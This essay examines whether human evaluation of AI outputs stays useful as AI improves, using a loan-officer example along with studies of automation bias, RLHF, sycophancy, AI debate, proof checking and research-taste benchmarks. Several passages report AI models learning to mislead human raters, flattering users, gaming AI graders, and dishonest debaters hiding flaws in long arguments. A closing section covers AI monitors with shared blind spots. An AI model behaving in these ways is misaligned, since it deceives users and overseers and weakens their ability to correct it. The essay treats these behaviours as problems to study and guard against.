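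The reply is a good defence of AI against the charge that it is unusually misleading, but it doesn't show that the human check works. The check is meant to catch wrong information, so it fails if reviewers accept that information for any reason. A fault in the bank's software can also show every officer the same wrong reason, whereas a mistaken colleague misleads only the few people who ask for advice.

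Evidence from ordinary practice is scarce and somewhat more reassuring. In the randomised trial reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, some doctors had a chatbot's assessment when they saw a patient. A classifier trained to tell their notes from those of doctors without an assessment did hardly better than chance, and the two groups' diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, which should have made the notes recognisably different. But the researchers did not plant errors, so the trial cannot show what the doctors would have done with a wrong assessment.

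### Rejecting good advice

Reviewers also make the opposite mistake of rejecting an algorithm's advice even when it is better than their own judgement. This tendency is called algorithm aversion, a term that became popular after a 2015 paper by the psychologists Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. They found that people lost confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if they had also seen it do better than a person. The medical reference service epocrates reports that algorithm aversion appears in 75 per cent of studies of algorithmic advice and is strongest among experts.

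In the first block of the heart-sound study, the AI was right on nine recordings out of ten, so anyone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 90 per cent. Participants averaged 81 per cent, so even if none of them caught the one error, they must have rejected more than 9 per cent of the correct recommendations. The same people later let 42 per cent of the AI's errors through.

Disliking AI does not necessarily protect people from its mistakes. In the experiment that presented identical advice under two labels, radiologists rated the advice lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI. Wrong advice still made the doctors less accurate, whichever label it carried.

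A reviewer can show both over-acceptance and aversion because both come from difficulty telling the AI's good answers from its bad ones. A general warning to be more sceptical does not remove that difficulty. Suppose such a warning leads the loan officer to catch 60 per cent of the AI's errors instead of 50, but also to overturn 10 per cent of its correct decisions instead of 5. With the AI that errs on 2 per cent of loans, wrong decisions per 1,000 applications would rise from 59 to 106.

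## Whether human evaluation stays useful as AI gets better

Reviewers already have trouble telling an AI's good answers from its bad ones, and better AI could make this harder because fewer people will recognise the remaining mistakes. People who expect human evaluation to stay useful give two main reasons. The first is that checking an answer can take much less skill than producing it, so a reviewer may still be able to evaluate an AI that is far better at the work. The second is that in matters of taste and value, what counts as good depends partly on what people judge to be good, however capable AI becomes.

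### Checking against producing

The number 8,051 is the product of two primes, 83 and 97. Finding them by trying each prime in order takes 23 attempts, while checking them takes one multiplication. With simple methods like these, the difference in work grows quickly as the numbers get longer, so a person with a calculator can check answers they could never have found.

Other claims are much harder to check. One run can confirm that a program crashes on a certain input, but no single run can confirm that it never crashes. Similarly, if the AI's summary mentions a fall in the roofer's income, the loan officer can confirm it with one look at the bank statements. But to confirm that the summary leaves out nothing important, the officer has to read the whole file, which is most of the work of writing a summary. Checking for omissions therefore takes more work than checking a claim when the output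 cites the evidence for it.

A different argument, from taste, is that people remain the judges of work whose quality depends on how they respond to it. An AI might write better wedding speeches than any of the guests could, but the speeches would be funny only if they amused people. Human preference was also the measure in a New York Times quiz that Benjamin Todd (2026) mentions in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*. Readers preferred AI-written text to passages by writers such as Cormac McCarthy and Ursula Le Guin more than half the time.

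This argument protects the human role less than it seems to. A reviewer who approves a wedding speech in advance is predicting how the guests will react, and a machine might predict that better. People's first reactions can also differ from what they would say after some thought. The argument is strongest when reviewers judge something for themselves, such as a picture for their own wall, because they don't have to predict anyone else's reaction.

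### Outputs too long or too hard to review

In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof ran to 17.4 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematics. At five seconds a line, which would be fast for mathematics, a person would need about 3,000 eight-hour days, or 12 working years, to read it. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, a weekly newsletter. Reading the shorter proof at the same speed would take 13 days.

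AI can therefore shorten its own work to a length that people can read. This is safe for a proof, because a computer can check the short version as strictly as the long one. No such check exists for a shortened loan file or log of an agent's actions.

Reviewers can also read a random sample. If the AI writes 200,000 case summaries a year and a careful reader finds no errors in a random 300 of them, the error rate is very probably below 1 per cent, because at a rate of 1 per cent a sample of that size would be free of errors only about 5 per cent of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). The calculation would be almost the same for 20 million summaries. Sampling doesn't catch errors in the summaries nobody reads, but it lets people judge a system whose output they could never read in full.

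Neither approach helps if the reviewer can't recognise an error when they see it. Xu and colleagues found few questions that people got right and a small AI model got wrong, and in some technical work the best models now outperform experts. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments in AI research. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for all of them. On eight open-ended tasks, the best human attempt needed 2.3 times as much computing power as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

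The comparison was fairly demanding because it used the best expert attempt on each task, with 24 experts in total and at least two per task. An expert who overruled Opus 5.5's choice of experiment on these tasks would probably have wasted computing time more often than saved it. Nobody had to judge the model's choices to learn this, because the score came from the results of the experiments. But people had to choose the tasks and decide what to measure.

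### What training on approval rewards

Most chatbots are trained partly on human approval. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model writes alternative answers to a request and people pick the one they prefer. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how much people will like an answer. They then adjust the chatbot so that the reward model gives its answers higher scores. The method made chatbots far more useful, but it rewards an answer that looks right to the raters even if it is wrong.

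A simpler procedure shows how this can go wrong. Suppose 1 per cent of a model's drafts are wrong but so persuasive that raters always prefer them to honest drafts. Someone who takes one draft at random gets a bad one 1 per cent of the time. Someone who generates 100 drafts and keeps the most approved gets a bad one whenever the 100 include at least one:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

Picking the favourite of 100 drafts has raised the error rate from 1 per cent to 63 per cent. With ten drafts it would be about 10 per cent, and with 1,000 almost 100 per cent. The selection alone causes this increase, even if the model has no intention to deceive.

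Better raters help less than one might expect. If they see through half of the bad but persuasive drafts, 0.5 per cent of all drafts still fool them, and picking their favourite of 100 still yields a bad draft 39 per cent of the time. To reduce that to 5 per cent, they would have to see through about 95 per cent of the bad but persuasive drafts. Real training changes the model gradually instead of picking whole drafts, and most persuasive answers are persuasive because they are right. But training still pushes the model towards answers that fool raters, and the push grows with the amount of optimisation.

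*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, 2024) found that ordinary RLHF made models better at convincing people their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. Participants had three to ten minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long text or a programming task. After RLHF, the share of wrong answers they accepted as correct rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming tasks. The trained models were more likely to defend a wrong answer with selected or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried.

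Those models were small, and the people had little time. Developers now also train models on tasks where a computer can test the answer, which removes the reward for merely looking right if the test is sound. Many tasks have no such test, and for these developers often use an AI judge, which can have its own weaknesses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which might not be what the user wanted. This is a commentator's impression rather than a measurement, but it is what one would expect from training against any imperfect judge.

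### Sycophancy

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is a likely result of training on approval, since people tend to like answers that agree with them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI later explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users who tried the update in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the other results looked good.

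In this case, many quick human ratings favoured the flattering model, but a few people who looked closely noticed the problem. OpenAI would have done better to give their judgement more weight.

People may also find it hard to notice sycophancy when they are the ones being flattered. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, including when users described manipulating or deceiving someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up. They still rated the sycophantic answers as better and trusted that model more.

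This weakens the argument from taste in the case of personal advice. People know best whether they liked a piece of advice, but not whether it was good for them. A friend who wasn't part of the conversation might judge that better.

By 2026, AI was helping to reduce the problem. Anthropic built agents that search the literature for ways to correct a known fault in another model, train that model for about half an hour, measure the result and try again. The agents reduced ten measurable faults in small models, including sycophancy. Anthropic considers this kind of research comparatively safe to automate because fixes are tested against an objective benchmark rather than judged by a fallible person. It contrasts this with Bowkis and colleagues' (2026) argument that automated research can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because people may miss the AI's errors. But the benchmark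 still depends on human judgement, since someone must first decide what counts as sycophancy. Agents that try many fixes against one benchmark could also find a fix that scores well without correcting the fault, as with the 100 drafts.

### Using AI to help the evaluator

If people can't judge a strong model's work unaided, another AI might help them. In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. Exposing a false claim should be easier than defending it, so the person should only need to follow the argument. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about stories that the debaters could read and quote from but the human judges could not read. People chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent without one.

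*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), by Salman Rahman and colleagues, tested debate on factual claims about subjects such as COVID-19, on which many participants already held firm views. Real disputes like these rarely come with a complete text that settles them. People judged the claims up to about 10 per cent more accurately after a debate than after talking to a single AI adviser. Debate also helped some of the people whose existing beliefs were mistaken, though less than it helped the others.

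The form of an AI's help matters, as it did for the radiologists. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Rishub Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people use an AI assistant to check whether AI-written statements were factually accurate. When the assistant showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, people relied on it too much. When it showed only the search results and evidence it had found, they trusted it more appropriately.

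Debate has a known weakness: a dishonest debater can build an argument so long that its opponent knows it must contain a mistake but can't find it. The human judge then has no reason to prefer the honest side. AI help may also fail if the model under review is much stronger than anything the reviewer can use to check it. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues had weaker AI models oversee stronger ones in four games and rated both sides as chess players are rated. They estimated that, with the stronger model 400 points ahead, oversight would succeed 52 per cent of the time in debate but only about 10 per cent when the task was to find a flaw planted in code.

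No people took part in those games, and 400 points is a large lead, enough to win ten times out of eleven. The results are still a reason to doubt that assistance will keep human evaluation reliable at every level of AI ability. Assistance seems to extend the range of work people can judge, by an amount that depends on the task.

### Proofs that a machine checks

A proof checker such as Lean completely takes over the job of checking whether a mathematical proof is valid. A person or an AI writes a statement in Lean's language, along with a proof that breaks down into elementary steps. A small core program tests whether each step follows from the earlier ones under fixed rules, and it rejects the whole proof if any step fails. The program checks only the logic, so training a model to sound convincing doesn't help its proofs pass, and a proof can pass even if no human can follow it.

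Lean checks that the proof establishes the statement, but not that the statement means what people think it does. The Riemann hypothesis states that all the points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from a well-understood series, have a "real part" of exactly 1/2. Mathematicians have long known that none of these points has a real part greater than 1. If someone accidentally restricted the formal statement to that region, it would be true simply because the region contains no zeros, and Lean would accept a short, valid proof of it. So someone who knows the subject has to read the statement and the definitions behind it. For a famous conjecture, this is usually a manageable amount of text, however long the proof is.

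Experts can also go on to read the proof. In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture with a research system that ran an unreleased Anthropic model. The theorem limits how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. To answer a yes-or-no question on most random inputs, an ordinary computer doesn't need exponentially more looks at the data than a quantum computer does. The proof has a Lean certificate, and Scott Aaronson, one of the two computer scientists the conjecture is named after, reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that human experts had gone through and understood it.

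The certificate had already established that the theorem was true. By reading the proof, the experts learned why it is true, which may help them see where else the method works. Such reading is valuable to mathematicians, but it is no longer quality control. If no human can understand the next proof, people will lose the explanation but will not have to doubt the result.

The same technique works for software, though choosing what to prove is harder. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it found. Their announcement, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, compares this with seL4, the core of an operating system, which took 20 person-years to verify.

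One new result is that certain test programs, built from a library for RISC-V chips, can't crash with a memory error. It applies to programs that do one thing at a time, on any input up to a set size. An engineer who relies on it needs to know whether the real product stays within those limits. A program without memory errors can also still give wrong answers.

Even a full description of correct behaviour is easy to get wrong. Suppose a company asks for proof that a sorting program always returns its list in ascending order. A program that throws away the list and returns an empty one would meet that requirement. The company also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input, which it will do only if someone thinks of it. For its software, the bank would need a formal definition of a sound loan, which nobody has. A proof could show that the software never reads the wrong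 applicant's file, but not that the roofer deserves credit.

### Where people still judge better

Research planning has no equivalent of a proof checker, and its results may take years to arrive. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can recognise good plans for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored them. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

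In the final test, a model has to pick which proposal the human scorer preferred in each of 92 pairs. Other researchers, who had not discussed those proposals with the scorer, agreed with the scorer's preference an estimated 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched it 60 per cent of the time. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which do very well on other tests, were near the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

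Even the 60 per cent may overstate the models' ability. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models on 92 pairs, and if all of them had guessed at random, the best would have been expected to score about 60 per cent. Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing, because it scored only 48 per cent when allowed little reasoning and improved when allowed more. But Sarah Wang's rerun in November 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, gives no sign that newer models are catching up. Two of them scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With so few pairs, a model that guesses can easily score anywhere between 40 and 60 per cent, so a score below chance doesn't necessarily mean that a model has bad taste.

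Some of the models' mistakes look fixable. Each proposal answered a research question, and the instructions told both people and models not to dwell on how well it did so, but the models still did. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 points. On the 74 pairs where the proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 reached 69 per cent accuracy.

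The human figure of 77 per cent depends on how Baig and colleagues selected the cases. Before discussion, and with no filtering, one researcher's preference matched another's only 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68 per cent when they kept only preferences that people still held with strong confidence after discussion, and to 77 per cent when they also required the two scores to differ by at least two points out of five. The test therefore consists of cases that at least one person found clear. Selecting instead for cases on which the models were confident might have produced a different gap. On an ordinary pair of proposals, a single human reviewer would probably be a poor guide to what other reviewers think.

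The researchers' recorded discussions help explain why they disagreed. In 17 per cent of cases, one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9 per cent, one didn't know about earlier work. Conversation can correct these mistakes. But 23 per cent of disagreements came from different expectations about how the research would turn out, and 21 per cent from giving different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty. A reader of *TASTE* on the LessWrong forum objected that neither side gave a considered opinion, because people had only about ten minutes per proposal and the models used little computing effort and had no web search. The published timings support the ten-minute figure, since the researchers had 90 minutes of solo reading and an hour of discussion for every 15 proposals.

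The test's main limit is that it measures agreement with people. Nobody carried out the 50 proposals to find out which led to useful research. If the ten researchers shared a fashionable but mistaken view, a model with better judgement would have lost marks for disagreeing with them. In TasteVal, which scored results instead of opinions, the best model did better than the experts. Choosing the next experiment on a set problem, as in TasteVal, is a narrower skill than deciding which problem deserves months of work. But the contrast between the results is a reason for caution about treating the 77 per cent as proof of better human judgement.

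*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has a similar difficulty. It gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell well short on specific approaches. A brilliant idea that no human group happened to pursue would have counted as a miss.

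A better test would use events whose outcomes don't depend on what the judges think. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test, built from 4,760 scientific advances. Six models predicted whether a described advance would happen by a certain date. None scored above 53 per cent, while always answering "no" would have scored 57 per cent. GPT-5.4 picked the right technical approach from four options 79 per cent of the time, so a lack of scientific knowledge is unlikely to explain its poor forecasts. The published comparison includes only models, so it doesn't show whether scientists would forecast better, and the newest model tested, GPT-5.4, is no longer among the strongest.

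Others rely on experience rather than tests. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, writes that human scientists remain better at identifying questions that are important and not merely tractable. King led the development of Adam, an early robot scientist, and so doesn't doubt that machines can do research, but the survey offers no experiment to support the claim. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gives some indirect support for a continuing human role. Hong tried six leading models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for employees, so people who use the models for such work still have faults to find.

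Todd thinks that these advantages won't last. On a test of more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety, models' scores have been moving steadily closer to those of experts. If the trend since 2023 continued, they would match the experts in the first half of 2028. Todd argues that people mistake AI being worse at something for AI not improving at it, and that judgement-heavy tasks are only a couple of years behind mathematics and coding. The trend is evidence against treating research taste as a permanent human speciality. But the near-chance scores on TASTE show that progress can be uneven. The test of arguments also scores models against experts' ratings, so matching the experts would not show that those ratings were correct.

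### Which kinds of output will still need people

Whether human evaluation stays useful seems to depend more on what other ways there are to tell if the work is good than on how difficult the work is.

| Output | What can show whether it is good | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs and verified software | A proof checker | Whether the proved statement is the one that matters |
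| Work with a measurable result, such as faster code | Tests and measurements | Whether the measure reflects what they want |
| Long factual work, such as case summaries | Records and sources, searched with AI help | Disputed evidence, and samples of the rest |
| Research plans and strategy | Results, often years later | Which plan to back before the results exist |
| Stories, designs and personal advice | People's reactions, ideally after reflection | What they like, and whether it does them good |

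Reading every line of long factual work looks like the human task least likely to last. The volume is growing, people are slow, and those who stop doing the work themselves may lose the skill to check it. Reviewers will still be able to check samples for as long as they can recognise an error when AI shows them the evidence.

The human role in choosing what to prove or measure is more secure for now, because a machine can satisfy the wrong requirement perfectly without any sign of the mistake. AI can help find flawed requirements, for example by pointing out that a program could meet a requirement for sorted output by returning an empty list, but only the people who want the software can confirm that a corrected requirement is what they meant.

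People do better than AI at judging research plans in the only test that compares them directly, but their lead is in agreeing with each other about clear cases. That lead could disappear after a few better models, or matter little once someone compares the choices of people and AI with how the research turned out. Human judgement is more secure on matters of taste, at least where the people judging an output are the ones it is for.

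The loan officer's job includes several of these tasks. Software will probably become better than the officer at checking that a summary matches the bank statements, if it isn't already. How much risk the bank should take on people recovering from an injury depends on what its owners, customers and regulators want from it. They may disagree, and such conflicts of values are also a reason to let people decide, regardless of how accurately they judge.

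## Reasons for human authority that do not depend on accuracy

Suppose the bank's AI comes to decide loans better than any officer, even in awkward cases like the roofer's. Anyone who still wants a person to have the final say must justify the extra wrong decisions by some other benefit, such as having someone to hold responsible, giving applicants reasons they can dispute, or protecting against an AI with the wrong aims. Only some of these justifications would lapse if AI improved enough. They also differ in whether they require a person at each decision or only people in charge of the system.

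### What less accurate decisions cost

If the AI alone gets 1 per cent of 200,000 applications a year wrong, and giving officers the final say raises that to 3 per cent, human authority adds 4,000 wrong decisions a year. Some of those applicants lose a loan they could have repaid, others get one they can't repay, and it is little comfort to them that a person made the mistake.

Huq (2020) reports in *A Right to a Human Decision* that in 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes and went back to human decisions under pressure from the community. The human decisions found defective pipes at a far lower rate, so some households presumably kept a bad pipe for longer.

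Delay does harm too. The Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas defends a right to a human decision but also presents the case against it. Tasioulas (2023), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, puts the backlog of court cases at 30 million in India and 80 million in Brazil. The US state of Nevada planned to have AI draft rulings on disputed unemployment benefits for a human referee to approve or revise. *Reason giving without reasoners* (AUSPUBLAW, 2025) reports that the aim was to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. At that rate, a referee could issue 96 rulings in an eight-hour day instead of two or three, and people with no income would wait much less time for an answer.

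Solove and Matsumi (2023) reply in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that the flaws of human decision-makers do not establish that machines should take over, because deciding about people involves special emotional and moral considerations that comparisons between humans and machines overlook. Tasioulas gives an example from bail. A judge normally weighs the gravity of the charge, the strength of the evidence and the effect on the defendant's dependants, as well as the risk that the defendant will abscond or reoffend, so an algorithm that predicts that risk better than the judge outperforms the judge at only one part of the job.

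That is a good reason to check what "more accurate" means before giving up human control. But it doesn't justify keeping that control if the machine is better at the whole job. In that case, the people harmed by human errors have a strong claim to the better decision, and any other reason for human authority has to outweigh that claim.

### Conflicts of value

In *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025) separates questions of fact from questions of value. He says anyone would choose the AI if it diagnosed cancer better than a doctor. But he thinks there is no factual answer to what a country's immigration policy should be, or whether one neighbour's right to play music outweighs another's right to quiet. If there is no correct answer, an AI's accuracy gives it no advantage, so he expects such judgements to remain with people.

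The lack of a correct answer doesn't by itself justify human authority, because a person's choice would then be no more correct than a machine's. The argument probably also needs a democratic premise, that people who have to live under a rule should have a say in making it.

Choosing how to combine people's values is itself a conflict of value. In response to Schneier's essay, one reader objected that once a society has made this choice, there probably is a best answer, and AI might find it more easily than people would. But that answer depends on the method chosen. Suppose 30 residents would each gain one unit of pleasure from a late concert, and ten others would each lose four units through lack of sleep. If the town votes, the concert is allowed by 30 to 10. If it adds up the gains and losses, the concert is forbidden, because the total loss is 40 and the total gain is 30. An AI can do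 both calculations perfectly, but neither result shows which method the town should use.

This reason for human authority would hold even if the machine never made mistakes. However, it mostly requires people to control the system. Schneier himself suggests that people could work out the rules, let machines apply them, and decide the hard cases themselves.

Even if an AI knew each loan applicant's exact chance of repaying, someone would have to decide how many sound borrowers a bank may turn away to avoid one default. The bank's board can set that figure once for everyone, within limits set by regulators. If each loan officer chose a figure, two applicants with identical records might get different answers.

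Tasioulas points out that when several values bear on a case, several decisions may be equally reasonable, so apparent inconsistency between judges may sometimes be legitimate disagreement. That makes it harder to write a rule in advance for sentencing than for overdrafts. Even legitimate disagreement is still unfair to a defendant who happens to get the harsher judge.

### Judgement and calculation

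In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, built Eliza, a chatbot that imitated a therapist by turning people's remarks into questions. He thought of it mainly as a parody. According to Tasioulas, Weizenbaum was alarmed when users confided in it and medical journals discussed treating hundreds of patients at once with improved versions of it.

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that there are some jobs a machine should not have, whether or not it can do them, because "respect, understanding, and love are not technical problems". One way to put his argument is that some tasks, such as comforting a patient, consist partly of one person's understanding of another. A machine may produce the same words without understanding anyone, so replacing the person removes part of what the patient came for, even if the words are excellent.

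The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith bases a similar conclusion on what machines are. In a 2019 book, he contrasted judgement with "reckoning", the calculation, sometimes very sophisticated, that AI does. The University of Toronto summarises his idea of judgement as dispassionate thought that rests on ethical commitment and responsible action. If important decisions need judgement and machines only reckon, people should make those decisions. Smith did not expect more computing power to change this, because he thought the obstacle was how algorithms engage with the world, according to Philosophy Now's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*.

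MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Humans Lose When We Let AI Decide* warns that people who delegate decisions to AI may come to see the right decision as simply the correct result of a calculation, and stop using their own imagination and empathy. The article presents this as a risk but does not measure it.

The American law professor Eugene Volokh, one of Tasioulas's main opponents, thinks only the result matters. If an AI's judgments persuade a panel of expert lawyers at least as well as human judges' do, he sees no good reason to refuse an AI judge. Tasioulas responds with the example of mercy. A judge who shortens a sentence because the offender had an abusive childhood may be moved by the thought that their own life could have gone the same way. An AI could pass the same sentence, but it could not express that fellow feeling, because it has never lived a human life.

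Huq replies that mercy is a poor foundation for a right because nobody is entitled to it. He also notes that some people prefer to deal with a machine. Woebot, a chatbot therapist, had between one and two million users when he wrote, and some found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. This weakens Weizenbaum's case in therapy, the field that prompted it. Patients who mainly want relief may get it from a chatbot, even if a chatbot cannot satisfy those who want another person to understand them.

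Better machines would not refute Weizenbaum's argument, which doesn't depend on what machines can do, but they might refute Smith's, which includes a claim about AI that future systems could disprove. Both arguments require a person to be involved in individual cases, but only in a small number of them. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, lists likely examples in *Are rights sufficiently human in the age of the machine?* (2024): removing a child from its parents, switching off life support and weighing emotional mitigation in a criminal sentence. Most people would probably not add a car loan to that list. The arguments also apply only if the person exercises judgement, and an officer who spends two minutes on each file is mostly reckoning.

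### Accountability and the moral crumple zone

*AI decision-making* (Bonderud, 2025) quotes the best-known argument from accountability, which comes from a 1979 IBM training manual. The manual says that a computer "can never be held accountable" and therefore "must never make a management decision". The unstated premise is that whoever makes a decision must be able to explain it and accept the consequences if it was wrong.

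This premise is doubtful, because people and companies often answer for decisions they did not make one by one. If a cash machine pays out too little, the bank has to put it right, though no clerk approved the withdrawal. A bank could be answerable for its lending software in the same way. But responsibility can get lost inside a company, and Guy Pearce, a consultant whom Bonderud interviews, warns that "shared accountability often leads to no accountability". Having an officer sign each loan seems to solve this, since a named person is then responsible for every mistake.

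But the owner may have had little control over the mistake. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame the nearest human operator for the failures of an automated system. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of how much cooling water was left, so operators had to infer it from the level in another tank, which remained full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The operators had made mistakes, but others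 had designed the misleading control room, and managers had put off repairing a filter that had been clogging for weeks.

Self-driving cars create the same risk. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency, faced possible charges of vehicular manslaughter. Such blame is sometimes fair. Bonderud describes a fatal 2024 crash in which a Tesla driver admitted looking at a phone while the car was driving itself. The driver could have put the phone down, but people are bad at this kind of monitoring, as Bainbridge pointed out, so whoever designed the job shares the responsibility.

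Tasioulas thinks responsibility for a system is sometimes not enough. Punishing someone treats them as a responsible adult, and he argues that full respect may require a sentencer who can take responsibility for that particular sentence. The designers' responsibility is too remote and too widely shared to replace the sentencer's. He cites the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who would herself prefer an algorithm but found that offenders she worked with preferred a human judge, even when they knew the judge might make more errors.

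Even an excellent system will make some mistakes, so someone will need to answer for its decisions as long as machines can't be held accountable. For most decisions, that person should be whoever can change or stop the system. The case for involving a person in each decision is strongest in criminal punishment, but it holds only if the judge has real control. Adding a loan officer who has neither the time nor the information to disagree with the system gives the bank someone to blame but doesn't help the applicant.

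### Reasons that the applicant can dispute

The roofer can object to the refusal only if he knows the reason for it. If he is told that his income fell for five months, he can reply that he was injured and has recovered. Tasioulas therefore argues that people are owed reasons that they can understand and that justify the decision. If machines can't give such reasons, a person should decide, or at least hear the appeal.

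A program can reach a correct result for a bad reason. Tasioulas mentions an image-recognition program that told wolves from huskies by checking for snow in the picture. Another program, Lex Machina, predicted the outcomes of American patent cases better than patent lawyers did, using details such as the names of the judges and law firms. A litigant who lost because of such details would rightly object.

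Huq accepts that machines can make unfair mistakes, but doubts that a right to a human decision is the remedy. He discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance because of an error in an automated background check. One conscientious official looked into the case and found the mistake. Huq argues that her story supports human review less than it seems to, because people whom the system had rightly refused would appeal too, and officials can't easily tell the two groups apart.

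Suppose the system refuses 50 people wrongly and 200 rightly, and all of them appeal. If the official grants 80 per cent of the first group's appeals and 25 per cent of the second's, the appeals correct 40 mistakes and create 50 new ones. When housing is scarce, those 50 places are no longer available to people who qualify. Huq adds that wealthier and better-informed people may be more likely to appeal, whether or not they have a good case. He would rather repair the system for everyone, and proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision".

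He also doubts that human decision-makers are as open as the argument assumes. Officials often give no reasons, and people can't fully see into one another's minds. As for dignity, a benefits claimant may find it more humiliating to describe their problems to an impatient stranger than to a machine.

Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for letting individuals challenge AI decisions as well as regulating the systems. The two approaches complement each other, because a company may first learn of a fault from a complaint. Huq himself allows that individual reviews might help diagnose problems with a system. But Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the limited form of this right in EU data law has failed in all its purposes, from ensuring accuracy to protecting dignity. He wants the law to strengthen people's agency by means other than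 placing a human in the loop.

The demand for reasons may not always favour people. Current AI can already read the roofer's letter and explain its answer in plain language. If developers could guarantee that the explanation matched how the AI reached its decision, and the AI reconsidered when an applicant supplied new facts, it could satisfy much of this demand.

The argument doesn't require a person to review every loan. Tasioulas distinguishes a duty to let people opt out of an automated decision, a duty to let them appeal to a person, and a duty to ban automated decisions whatever people prefer. The first two apply only when someone asks. If 3,000 of the bank's 200,000 applicants appealed each year and an officer spent half an hour on each appeal, the work would take 1,500 hours, compared with almost 6,700 hours for a two-minute check of every application. The bank could therefore spend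 15 times as long on each case it reviewed while using less than a quarter of the staff time.

### An AI with the wrong aims

The safety argument for keeping an independent person who can stop an AI is that the AI can score well on every test and still have an aim its developers did not intend. That aim may show only when the AI meets a new situation or gains more power, so its accuracy so far doesn't prove that it will remain safe. A second AI could monitor it, but models trained in similar ways may have the same fault.

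An AI can cause harm even when its aim is benign. In an interview for *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017), the Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene compared a flexible AI to an employee told to solve a problem. Nobody tells the employee not to break the law or spend all the company's money, because a sensible person takes that for granted. Greene wondered how anyone could delegate an open-ended task to a machine without leaving everything else to it as well.

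Shared faults make additional AI monitors less useful. Suppose two monitors each miss 10 per cent of dangerous actions. If their misses are unrelated, only 1 per cent of dangerous actions will get past both. But if half of each monitor's misses come from a shared blind spot, about 5.3 per cent will. Adding a third monitor with the same blind spot would reduce this only to 5.0 per cent. Adding instead a person who caught half of the remaining dangerous actions would reduce it to 2.6 per cent, even if that person were much less reliable overall than any of the monitors.

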